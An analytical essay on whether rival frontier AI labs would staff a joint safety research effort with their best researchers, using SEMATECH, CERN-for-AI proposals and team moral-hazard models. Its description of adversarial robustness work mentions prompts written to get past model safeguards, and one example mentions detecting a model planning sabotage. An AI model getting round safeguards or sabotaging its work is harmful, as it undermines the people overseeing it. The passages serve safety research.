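# Whether rival AI labs would staff a shared safety research effort with their strongest researchers

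## What a shared safety research effort is and who decides its staffing

A shared safety research effort is one in which rival AI companies jointly fund, staff or direct research on making AI systems safe, in one place or several. Various proposals call for such an effort among the frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms compete for customers and for the same researchers, and they already employ many of the people best able to do the shared work. A joint effort could therefore have ample money and a good plan but still do mediocre research if those people stayed where they were.

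Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a 2023 joint announcement with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, defined frontier models as large models that surpass the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Under that definition, a model soon stops being a frontier model as newer ones surpass it, and a researcher who left a lab a year ago may no longer know how the lab builds its current models.

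The same announcement listed several kinds of safety research, including mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes a given answer. They might look for an internal pattern that appears only when the answer is false. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check work that is too long or difficult to check unaided, for instance by training one model to point out flaws in code that another wrote. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. To improve it, researchers write prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, then strengthen the safeguards against those that worked.

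Much of this work depends on model access, meaning permission to study a lab's models, including unreleased ones, to a specified depth. A researcher who can only send a model questions and read its answers can attack its safeguards but can do very little interpretability research, because that requires access to the model's internal states.

### Four forms of shared effort

In a joint laboratory, the member companies lend staff to a common site. The American chip industry ran one called SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 companies that began in 1987. The US Department of Defense contributed about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), an audit by the US General Accounting Office for Congress, counted 181 lent employees, called assignees, in SEMATECH's operating divisions that September. They filled 51 per cent of the posts there.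 Assignees typically stayed for two years, then took what they had learned back to their companies. Permanent employees normally filled the jobs in finance, law and communications, where there was little technology to carry back.

An independent body employs its own people, whom it may well have recruited from the companies it serves. It can be hard to distinguish from a joint laboratory. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. INPO also lends people to the industry. Place, an INPO executive, was once on loan to the utility Xcel Energy as a vice president. INPO reviews plants and accredits training programmes, so it is a much better precedent for staffing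 a safety body than for running research.

The state employs and pays the staff of a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Such an institute counts as a shared effort only to the extent that several rival labs provide it with people or give it access to their models.

The least demanding form of shared effort is a joint project whose members stay at their employers. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) describes a joint evaluation exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, which focused on models already available to the public. Felstead lists other work that labs could do in this way, including test attacks on one another's models, exchanges of reports on safety incidents and near misses, and shared use of computing power.

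The industry-wide body closest to a shared safety research effort in December 2026 is the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit that grew out of the 2023 announcement. Neither the Forum nor the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI amounts to a joint laboratory. The Forum writes guidance, helps member firms exchange information about threats and pays for outside research, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027, and it would set rules for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

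### Secondment, direct hire and the research joint venture

A secondment is a fixed-term loan of an employee to another body, with a right to return. The University of Oxford tells its departments that a secondment usually needs two agreements: the existing employment contract, and a separate secondment agreement between the employer, the host and the employee. The employer keeps control of the employment contract. According to the Local Government Association's *A guide to the law on secondments* (2020), a host in Britain that wants to dismiss a seconded employee can only end the secondment, which immediately revives her contract with the employer. The employer must then decide whether to discipline her. SEMATECH, in Texas, had a similar arrangement, in which the member company kept paying its assignee's salary and the consortium reimbursed the company.

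A seconded researcher works for one organisation while another decides whether she is promoted. That may well affect what she chooses to work on and how frank she is with colleagues from rival firms.

A direct hire resigns from her lab, works only for the shared body, and has no right to return. Hiring this way may be awkward for a body that relies on the labs' goodwill. SEMATECH would not take on an assignee permanently without the member company's agreement, reasoning that companies would otherwise hesitate to send their better people. That rule makes sense for a laboratory that depends on loaned staff. If an independent body applied it to everyone at the frontier labs, it would give the labs a veto over its main source of recruits.

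"Research joint venture" is a wider term that covers any arrangement in which competing firms do research together and share the results. The firms need not share a building or a payroll. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the American statute that softens competition law for such ventures, defines them broadly to include theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety collaborations could meet this definition. On that reading, both a joint laboratory and a project between two teams working from their own offices might qualify.

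One motive for a joint venture is to avoid paying for the same research several times. The economists Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members spent slightly less on research than they otherwise would have, and took this as a sign that the consortium had spared them duplicate work. The effect was only marginally significant, and *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, finds conceptual and statistical faults in their study. If Irwin and Klenow's interpretation is right, it also suggests that a lab may be tempted to free-ride, sending weaker researchers and leaving the hard part to its rivals because it will receive the results anyway.

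### The company's decision and the researcher's decision

Getting a particular researcher into a shared effort takes two decisions. Her lab has to release her, and she has to want to go.

How much the lab's and the researcher's decisions each matter depends on the form of the effort. A secondment needs both to agree. A direct hire formally needs only the researcher's agreement, since an employee can resign, although her lab can make it expensive for her to leave. In a joint project the lab's decision matters most, because the lab sets aside some of her hours and her job otherwise stays the same. The host also has a say, but this was seldom the obstacle at SEMATECH, whose employment manager told GAO that the consortium had rejected only a handful of applicants.

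A lab may sometimes be able to order a researcher to join the shared effort. McWhinney and Jobling, in *How to deal with a secondment*, advise employers to check whether a reluctant employee's contract requires her to accept one. But an order would probably do little good here, because a researcher whom every rival lab would like to hire could resign rather than go, and her employer would then lose her altogether.

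Suppose Ruth leads interpretability work at a frontier lab, and a new joint laboratory asks for her for two years. She would like to go because the work is interesting and she would learn how three rival labs approach it. Her manager refuses because the lab plans to release a model in four months, and the safety checks rely on tools that only Ruth's team understands. The manager offers two capable junior colleagues instead.

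In a second case, the chief executive has publicly promised to lend the lab's best people and tells Ruth that she can start on Monday. This time Ruth refuses, because the joint laboratory cannot give her the unreleased models she studies now, and she suspects that the promotion she expects next year would go to somebody who stayed.

In both versions the joint laboratory gets a polite refusal, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. They need entirely different remedies, because offering Ruth more money wouldn't address the safety checks, nor would offering it to her lab address the promotion.

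Researchers will join only if their lab agrees to release them and they want to go. Suppose Ruth's lab has twenty researchers of her standard. The lab would release ten of them, and ten want to go. Anywhere from zero to ten would leave, depending on how many are in both groups. Neither a poll of researchers nor a pledge from the company would establish that number.

In SEMATECH's early years, both the companies and their engineers influenced who joined. One senior assignee told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to be interviewed. About 10 per cent of applicants turned down SEMATECH's offers, some because their own company had offered them something better, others because they or their spouses did not want to move. These figures do not show whether the companies' screening or the engineers' own choices ruled out more people, because the 10 per cent leaves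 out engineers who never applied. The seven-to-one ratio also does not show whether the company was choosing its best people or holding them back.

### What "strongest" could mean

SEMATECH tried to set a written standard for the employees its members assigned to it. It wanted people with five to ten years of directly related experience, in the top 10 to 15 per cent of their field, whose peers recognised the quality of their work. One member company also looked for superior performance ratings, and for about five years' service so that an assignee would have good contacts within the company. A member's financial contribution generally determined how many technical employees it could assign, which ranged from 3 to 27 per company. A head count is easier to write into an agreement and verify than an employee's standing in their field.

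The most visible measure of an AI safety researcher's strength is what she has published and how much other people have built on it. This measure underrates people whose employers have kept their best work internal, and overrates those who did their important work some years ago.

Outsiders can partly judge researchers' seniority from public profiles and company announcements, but job titles are of limited help because labs often call people of very different standing "member of technical staff". The most senior people may also spend their time managing, so lending a head of research might add little research to the shared effort.

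The advantage of using pay to identify the strongest researchers is that it shows how much the lab itself values them. A company may praise many employees as outstanding, but it will match a rival's enormous offer for only a few. However, pay also depends on when a researcher joined, how the company's shares have done since, and how badly another employer wanted her. Outsiders also rarely know what researchers are paid. Even within SEMATECH, the consortium and its members closely guarded assignees' salaries.

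The remaining measure is a researcher's knowledge of current training methods, including what goes into the newest models, which techniques shaped their behaviour, and what went wrong along the way. This may be the most valuable thing she brings to a shared effort, since a safety method that works only on last year's models is of limited use. Close colleagues can judge this knowledge, but it is the measure outsiders are least able to observe, because they mostly cannot judge it from her papers and her employer has every reason to keep the details private.

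These measures can rank the same people very differently. A celebrated scientist with an advisory role may have an excellent record but only a vague idea of the current training run, while the young engineer who kept that run going may have published nothing. A lab that wanted to look generous without giving up much could send the scientist, keep the engineer, and truthfully announce that it had lent one of the most distinguished people in the field.

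The senior assignee who described his company's screening also told GAO that it was important to start with high-quality assignees because they help to attract others. If that holds for AI, the quality of the first group would affect later recruitment as well as the group's own work. Other researchers would be harder to fool about that quality, because they would know, or could find out, which of their peers had joined.

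## Three answers to the question

People who have considered pooling safety research disagree about whether the effort's first researchers would be any good. Some expect the labs to keep their best people. Others expect strong researchers to join anyway if a respected scientist leads the new body and it has enough computing power. Still others think nobody needs to move, because researchers can work on shared problems while staying at their own labs.

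### The labs would keep their best people

What follows is a reconstruction of the pessimistic answer. Its parts come from several works, most of which address other questions. It runs like this:

1. During a race, a lab's strongest researchers are worth more to it at home than on loan.
2. Lending them brings the lab only part of the benefit, since its rivals receive the results as well.
3. Those rivals cannot easily tell whether the lab has sent its strongest researchers or merely good ones.
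4. Each lab will therefore send merely good ones.

The first premise rests on the common industry fear that a lab easing off on capability research (making models more powerful) may lose its commercial lead to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this fear as an objection to any slowdown. Lending out a researcher who understands why the newest model misbehaves might also put a lab's lead at risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the frontier labs have publicly committed to safety but remain private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

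The race could ease, and if the labs slowed down together, each would lose less by sparing people. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the model that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets out, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab remains free to choose how much of its computing power goes to capability research. The model holds safety effort fixed, so it does not show how a lab would divide its people. But a staffing agreement would have much the same weakness if each lab remained free to choose whom to send.

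Some invented figures show how the second and third premises work together. Suppose four labs each lend one researcher to a joint laboratory for a year. Lending a very strong researcher would cost her own lab $5 million and produce results worth $3 million to each lab. Lending a merely good one would cost her own lab $1 million and produce results worth $1 million to each.

If all four labs send very strong researchers, each receives $12 million of results and comes out $7 million ahead. If all four send merely good ones, each comes out only $3 million ahead, so the labs should all prefer the first arrangement. But a lab that sends a merely good researcher while the others send very strong ones receives $10 million, gives up $1 million, and comes out $9 million ahead. A lab gains from this switch whatever the others do, since it loses $2 million of results and saves $4 million. Amanda Askell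 and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, describe the race to the bottom on safety as this kind of collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party thinks it gains more by defecting.

A contract could fix this if the labs had a measure of research strength that none of them could game. Publications, job titles and pay are all poor measures.

The result depends on the figures. If the very strong researcher's absence cost her lab less than $3 million, the lab would do best to send her, and no contract would be necessary. The pessimist's argument therefore works only if losing the strongest researchers costs a lab *much* more than losing the merely good ones. That might well be true in a close race between labs, but it is an empirical claim.

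A lab might also have better reasons than money for holding back its strongest researchers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contains the closest thing to a published version of the pessimistic answer. It compares four possible international bodies, including an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It says such a project could pull safety research away from the companies that build frontier AI. Safety researchers may do their best work where they can learn how the systems are made, and each lab needs enough of them in-house. On this view, Ruth's manager is being responsible when he refuses to release her four months before a launch.

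According to the same work, labs probably wouldn't readily grant the project enough model access, because a visitor might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or learn how to replicate it. If a lab won't share its models, it has little reason to lend the project researchers who need those models for their work.

As a remedy, it suggests offering the labs' researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests the same, partly because of the risk that a joint project would discourage labs from doing their own safety research. A dual appointment with protected time could help a good deal, though an advisory role would probably help much less.

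### Strong researchers would come for the mission

The optimists have made their case in much more detail. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, calls for a large European public institute devoted to trustworthy AI, which would appoint "respected and accomplished scientists who can inspire and encourage researchers to leave industry". It cites the British and American AI safety institutes, which it says attracted other strong people by hiring the prominent researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

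A leader might matter so much because a researcher who leaves a lab gives up her colleagues as well as her salary. Suppose ten interpretability researchers work at several labs, and each would move if she expected five of the others to come. They might all stay where they are for years, even though all ten would rather go. A scientist they all admire could break the deadlock by going first.

Computing power is the other main attraction. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics joined AI companies largely to test ideas at a scale universities could not afford, and that companies now advertise their computing resources to recruits. A public institute with comparable machines could presumably attract researchers the same way. They think mechanistic interpretability would suit such an institute especially well, since further progress there seems to need a lot of computing power. They would also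 house the researchers in one place, because they think talent is too scarce to spread around.

The work itself could also attract researchers. Juijn and colleagues believe that most private companies copy one another's strategies and avoid the riskier approaches to making AI trustworthy. If so, a researcher whose favourite idea has no commercial sponsor would have a reason to move even if she earned less. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the International Center for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that also published the first proposal, adds two more incentives: competitive pay and freedom from the usual public-sector bureaucracy.

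Others have made parts of the same case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that a publicly funded "CERN for AI Safety" would have different incentives from private projects, which should appeal to anyone tired of fitting safety work around product launches. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that an international project could draw researchers away from the labs, but also suggests that its stature could attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and the mathematician Cédric Villani signed a call for a European AI centre that would attract "visionary research teams", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. That centre would do general AI research, so their support is only weak evidence about a safety body.

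Reddel and Pataki, who are among the optimists, admit in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that it is easy to imagine a public AI project "being outrun in the talent stakes". They again propose hiring people like Irving and Christiano.

An advantage of this case is that Juijn and colleagues expect researchers to leave companies, so no manager has to release them. The arithmetic about four labs then doesn't apply to recruitment. But the institute they have in mind belongs to governments. In the 2025 blueprint, representatives of the member countries control it and companies only advise. A body funded by the labs could hardly survive by hiring away their researchers.

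A government body would also need models to study, and if it relied on the labs for access, it too would need their goodwill. The think tank wants the institute to train its own large models, perhaps one day the most advanced in the world. That would solve the access problem but make the institute another competitor. It might still do excellent safety research, but it would no longer be much of a shared effort among rival labs.

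### Nobody needs to move

Felstead favours direct work between labs, and thinks it allows a more hands-on exchange of expertise than one through a go-between such as the Frontier Model Forum. Testers from a rival lab may notice dangerous behaviour that a company's own staff have learned to overlook. Felstead also argues that labs working together gain a stake in one another's commitment to safety, which makes reckless behaviour less likely.

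There is another argument for leaving researchers at their own labs. Felstead quotes a European Union regulation according to which joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. A frontier researcher can contribute up-to-date knowledge of how her own lab builds its models, which her counterparts elsewhere lack. That knowledge would start to go out of date as soon as she moved to the shared effort.

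In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, begins by complaining that the best safety research engineer currently helps only one project, which may not even be the one with the most advanced AI. Brundage wants companies to test one another's systems, because some of the best experts on any company's safety problems work for its competitors. This is only a step towards a much larger goal, a single international project to develop frontier AI, possibly across several sites. Brundage's position is therefore somewhere between those who would build a central institution and those who would do without one.

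Brundage also has a partial answer to the temptation to cheat. One company could commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second could match it, the first could go to 3 per cent, and so on, so that neither has to risk much on the other's good faith. Companies could also make commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. This seems sensible for computing power, which the companies can measure. It would work less well for researchers, whose number is easier to verify than their quality.

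An online essay, *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, argues for looser growth, in which academics, applied researchers and policy specialists form many small collaborations that gradually join up. Its main objection to a central laboratory is that governments or companies would set too narrow a goal for a field that has not yet agreed on what its problem is. Scientists themselves sometimes oppose big laboratories. The essay notes that in the 1990s prominent condensed matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, testified to the US Congress against a giant particle accelerator because they thought it would take money from their own field. The essay still favours some shared infrastructure, and criticises a "mounting wall of secrecy" around the labs that limits their work with outsiders.

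The labs' statements fit this approach best. Yildirim reports that OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, described the top labs as working together to "prioritize safety", and that Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

This would appeal to Ruth because she could spend every Friday testing a rival's model, keep her team and her unreleased models, and stay in line for her promotion. But her lab would cut those Fridays first when a launch ran late, and the rival might never find out why her reports had become so thin. A lab could therefore put its strongest researcher's name on a joint project and give it very little of her time.

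How much researchers can do from their own labs probably depends on the research. Interpretability needs the deepest access to a rival's models, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that it may not need the newest and most sensitive ones. In the 2025 blueprint, networks of outside partners would do much of the work of the institute it proposes, while in-house teams would handle sensitive results and projects that need long, close collaboration. This arrangement supports much of the case for leaving researchers at their own labs.

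### Where the answers part

The biggest disagreement is over how much a lab loses by giving up a strong researcher. In the example of the four labs, the outcome depended on whether a very strong researcher's absence cost more than $3 million, and the pessimist thinks the loss to real labs is well above the equivalent threshold. Supporters of joint projects think the labs can reduce the loss to a few hours of work a week. Those who would recruit researchers outright don't need to persuade the lab to accept the loss, although a lab that expects to lose people may respond by paying them more or closing off its models.

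What a researcher would give up matters most when a shared body needs her to resign from her lab. A good salary would make up for only part of it if she also held unvested shares, or if two years away left her behind the field. She would give up almost none of this by working on a joint project. The pessimist's answer does not depend on what she would give up, because a lab can refuse to lend her.

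Every version depends partly on what the labs are allowed and willing to share. A central laboratory without current models would not attract Ruth, and a joint project whose members could exchange only published work would waste her skills. Commercial caution and the law can both limit sharing. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from collaborating, even if they would win.

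The optimists assume a lot about what researchers want. If academics moved to companies for the best machines, the same motive would keep safety researchers at the frontier labs. A new body would have to offer something else, such as independence, a wider choice of problems or the chance to help every lab at once. Some researchers would surely value these things, but others may think they can do more good by staying close to the people who decide when a model is safe to release.

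Past consortia are hard to interpret for a related reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all had fixed costs too high for any university and even for some countries. A physicist who wanted to use a machine like CERN's had few other places to go, whereas a frontier AI researcher already works at a lab that has the computers she needs. SEMATECH is a closer comparison because its members were rival companies that had their own chip plants and had to decide which engineers they could spare.

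## What a lab gains and loses by lending its best researchers

In the example of the four labs, each lab had only two kinds of researcher to choose from. A model in which researcher quality varies continuously is nearly as simple, and it separates two losses that the example combined. A lab loses the work a researcher would have done at home, and it gives up an advantage because its rivals also receive the results. The figures are again invented and only illustrate how these losses affect a lab's choice.

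### The contribution model

Suppose n labs staff a joint programme. Each lab chooses the quality, q, of the people it sends, and loses cq²/2 by sending them. Because q is squared, a lab loses little by sending competent people, but each further step towards the top of its own ranking adds more to the loss than the last.

The labs' contributions add up to a total, Q. Each unit of Q is worth b to every lab, but the lab loses a share r of that value because its rivals have the results as well. Each lab therefore gains

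(1 − r)bQ − cq²/2.

When a lab raises the quality q of the researchers it lends by one unit, it gains (1 − r)b and loses cq. A lab that considers only its own interests raises q until the two are equal, at q = (1 − r)b/c. If the labs decided together, they would count the benefit to all n of them and raise q to n(1 − r)b/c.

With four labs, b = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.4, each lab sends researchers of quality 6 if it decides alone and 24 if the four decide together. Each lab gains 126 when they decide alone and 288 when they decide together. But a lab that drops to 6 while the other three stay at 24 gains 450, so an agreement to send 24 would not hold without enforcement.

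Suppose a race doubles c because labs need all their researchers more urgently at home. The lab's own choice falls to 3 and the joint optimum to 12. The joint optimum is still four times the lab's own choice, because that ratio depends only on the number of labs. In this model, a race leaves free-riding proportionally the same but lowers the quality that even a perfectly enforced agreement would aim for, so a binding treaty might not be enough to release the best people.

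| Case (four labs, b = 10) | Each lab decides alone | The labs decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: c = 1, r = 0.4 | 6 | 24 |
| Race: c = 2, r = 0.4 | 3 | 12 |
| Rivals' use costs the lab nothing: c = 1, r = 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Rivals' use wipes out most of the value: c = 1, r = 0.9 | 1 | 4 |

### How much value a lab loses when rivals share the results

The loss, r, depends on what the research is for, and it is close to zero for work that helps prevent disasters. Suppose the programme finds a reliable way to detect that a model is planning sabotage, and a rival uses it to stop a disaster. The first lab loses nothing and may even gain, because a disaster at one company, besides hurting people, could lead to regulation of all of them.

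For a method that makes a model follow long instructions more faithfully, r is probably high. Such a method makes the model safer and easier to sell, and much of the method's commercial value depends on rivals not having it.

Much safety research falls somewhere between these cases, and nobody can be sure in advance where. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, grew partly out of safety research. It then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A manager who remembers that history will be wary of lending a researcher who might invent the next such method.

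A researcher also carries know-how that has little to do with the project she joins, and labs guard this closely. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab has much less control over what a researcher lets slip during two years with three rivals than over a document it can redact.

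Some of the value that a lab loses to competition goes to customers, as better or cheaper products. If all of it did, and we counted customers' gains along with the labs', the best quality in the starting case would be 40 instead of 24. Even the higher figure leaves out the people who neither build nor buy AI but would suffer in a disaster.

The value of b also differs between labs. *SEMATECH Revisited* describes a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Companies that both made chips and built computers with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while pure chipmakers such as Intel gained little. Some evidence suggested that companies outside the consortium gained too. By the same logic, an AI company with a large business to protect might get more from shared safety research than a smaller lab, and so would have more reason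 to send good people.

### What joint-venture theory adds

In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled a more careful version of this problem, in which two firms first decide how much to spend on cutting their production costs, then compete for customers. A fraction β of each firm's research also benefits the other. They asked whether the firms would do more research if they set their research budgets together.

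Whether firms do more research when they decide together depends on β. Under the model's simple demand curve, a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's. If firm A cuts its costs by a dollar, firm B loses one unit of sales to A, but B's own costs also fall by β dollars, which gains it 2β units. B therefore gains overall when β is above one half and loses when it is below. Firms that decide together take this effect on each other into account, so they do more research in the first case and less in the second.

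Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang extended the analysis in 1992 to firms that also pool their results. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang summarize what this literature found about a firm's "effective" research, meaning its own research plus whatever it receives from others. The models cover firms that pool results, set budgets together, do both, or do neither. Effective research is highest when firms do both. It is lowest, lower even than when they do neither, when firms pool results but set their budgets separately, because each is tempted to free-ride and knows that whatever it spends will help its competitor just as much.

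Under SEMATECH's original rules, each member company paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 per cent of the private share of the budget. But each company still decided which engineers to put forward. A shared safety effort could easily end up in the same position, with a firm agreement about budgets and a voluntary one about talent. If talent matters most, that would be uncomfortably close to the worst of the four arrangements.

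These models fit AI safety only loosely, because they assume that every firm in the industry joins and that research only lowers costs. A lab has no reason to mind its rivals using research that prevents a catastrophe, so the only remaining problem is ordinary free-riding.

Free-riding did not ruin SEMATECH, either. After the government's subsidy ended in 1996, the members kept funding it at levels above their earlier private contributions, so they evidently thought it worthwhile. But they were contributing money, and each member could see how much the others gave.

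### A contract can fix headcount but not talent

Labs could easily agree on how many researchers each would send, but they have no reliable measure for specifying how good those researchers must be.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes this kind of problem. Several people produce something together and divide the proceeds. Everyone can see the total output, but nobody can see how much effort anyone else put in. Holmstrom proved that if the team shares out exactly what it earns, no way of dividing it will get every member to put in the effort that would be best for the team as a whole.

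Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, argues that at the best level of effort, a little more work costs a team member exactly as much as it adds to output, so she will do it only if her own pay rises by the full amount. The same is true of her colleagues. In a team of four, each extra dollar of output would therefore have to raise every member's pay by a dollar, but there is only one dollar to share. This short version covers sharing rules in which pay changes smoothly with output. Border also gives a longer proof that covers rules with sudden jumps.

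Every lab can use all of the research results, whereas a team has to divide its earnings, but the same difficulty remains. In the starting case of the contribution model, a lab that adds one unit of quality gains 6 and gives the other three labs a total of 18. To make it choose the joint optimum, the others would have to pay it 18 for each unit by which total quality rises. But nobody can tell whose researchers raised the total, so every lab would need the same payment, which is impossible because payments among the four must sum to zero.

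Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the members no longer have to divide all their earnings among themselves. In Border's version, each member receives a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. Labs could do something similar with deposits. Cheating on the agreement earns a lab 450 instead of 288, a gain of 162. If every lab forfeited a deposit of slightly more than 162 to a charity whenever the total fell below 96, no lab would gain by being the only one to cheat.

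Such a scheme would be hard to run for research. Somebody would have to measure the output, and Flamm and Wang note that SEMATECH's members had never systematically tracked what the consortium was worth to them. Excellent researchers can spend two years on an idea that fails, and their labs would then lose their deposits through bad luck. And if each lab expected the others to send mediocre people, it would do the same, because it could not reach the target alone.

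A team may need an outsider even when its members have worked together for a long time. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) studies teams whose members have an ongoing relationship and know things their colleagues don't. If they have private knowledge about how to make the project succeed, the team can reach the best outcome without an outsider by having some members hold shares in the output and pay bonuses to the rest. If each member's private knowledge is only about her own cost of effort, the team needs an outsider. Labs are probably in the second position, because Ruth's manager knows how badly the lab would miss her, the other labs don't, and he has good reason to exaggerate.

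### Why a lab might send strong people anyway

The model leaves out several things that a lab could gain from being well represented. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise and use outside knowledge, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A written report on a new interpretability method may also leave out what went wrong before the method worked, which a lab would know if its own researcher had taken part.

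In the model, suppose each unit of quality brings the lab that sent it an extra 6 in learning that no other lab receives. The lab's own choice then rises from 6 to 12 and the joint optimum from 24 to 30, so the lab's choice goes from 25% of the optimum to 40%. But absorptive capacity is also a reason to keep able people at the lab, because someone there has to understand what the programme sends back. Absorptive capacity therefore favours short or part-time loans, from which researchers return before their knowledge of the lab's own models is out of date.

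Able people can also steer the agenda. SEMATECH's focus, in Flamm and Wang's words, "zigged and zagged in its first few years", so a persuasive engineer could have had much influence over where it settled. A lab that worries most about one kind of failure would want someone in the programme who could argue for studying it. However, a senior person who spends a day a month on the steering committee can do much of this, so the lab may see no need to lend that person for research.

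A lab has another reason not to cheat if it deals with the other labs repeatedly. Suppose the four labs renew their contributions every year, and all of them permanently cut their contributions to 6 once they catch one cheating. The cheating lab gains 162 in the first year, then loses 162 in every later year because it receives 126 instead of 288. Cheating brings no net gain as long as the lab values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

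That test looks easy to pass because it assumes that the other labs notice within a year. If they take three years, a lab passes only if it values each year at about 79 per cent or more of the one before. A lab that expects the race to be over by then, or expects to be too far ahead to need partners, would fail. SEMATECH's members could leave after two years' notice, and three withdrew in 1992.

Finally, contributions to safety research may not add up as the model assumes. If one breakthrough is enough for everybody, the best single contribution matters more than the total. Suppose a problem needs one outstanding team, a lab would lose 50 by sending that team, and every lab would gain 60 from a solution. One lab would then gain by sending its team even if the others sent nobody. But each lab would prefer that another did it, so they might all wait. A lab that can make the breakthrough alone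 could also do the work in-house and publish the result, without any shared effort.

Of these replies, the argument from learning seems the strongest here, because the lab gets that benefit whether or not its rivals cooperate. None of the replies helps much if c is very large.

### What the labs' spending reveals about the cost

Pay is the most visible evidence about c. In June 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers joined Meta over the following weeks. The *New York Times* reported that summer that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down about half that.

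That offer comes to more than $60 million a year for one person. SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million, in 1980s dollars, would have paid for three such people. If the employer valued him at least as much as it paid him, the four-lab example's $5 million cost for a very strong researcher's absence is far too low for the few people at the top of the market.

But these offers are an unreliable estimate of c. Meta was building a new team in a hurry, and it may have paid partly to weaken its rivals. It was also hiring people to make models more powerful, and safety researchers may be paid much less. Most of the money usually comes as shares that an employee earns by staying. On the other hand, the offers understate the risk that colleagues from competing labs will recruit a researcher during her two-year loan.

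Labs also regularly lose staff and keep operating. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with about 67 per cent of OpenAI's. These figures cover all employees, so they do not measure how much losing the best ones would harm a lab, but they do suggest that a lab could survive lending a few researchers.

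What a lab loses by lending a researcher also depends on what that researcher can do only inside the lab. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report of the same main title. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

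At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, a shared body would need $600,000 a year per researcher just to match the median user, or $60 million for a hundred researchers. A researcher who worked like the heaviest users would cost more than $5 million a year. The body might negotiate a discount, since the listed price is presumably well above what the labs pay to run their own models. Even so, a researcher who moved without this support would get much less done, so the shared body would gain less than her lab gave up.

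Money alone would not get a researcher on loan the models she could use at her lab. The Rundown AI points out that labs can use a new model internally before outside researchers have access to it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, and that the companies run them with vastly more computing power than outsiders can.

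Computing power may be a smaller obstacle for safety research than these figures suggest. Anthropic has said that such research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A good deal of computing power is also available outside the labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

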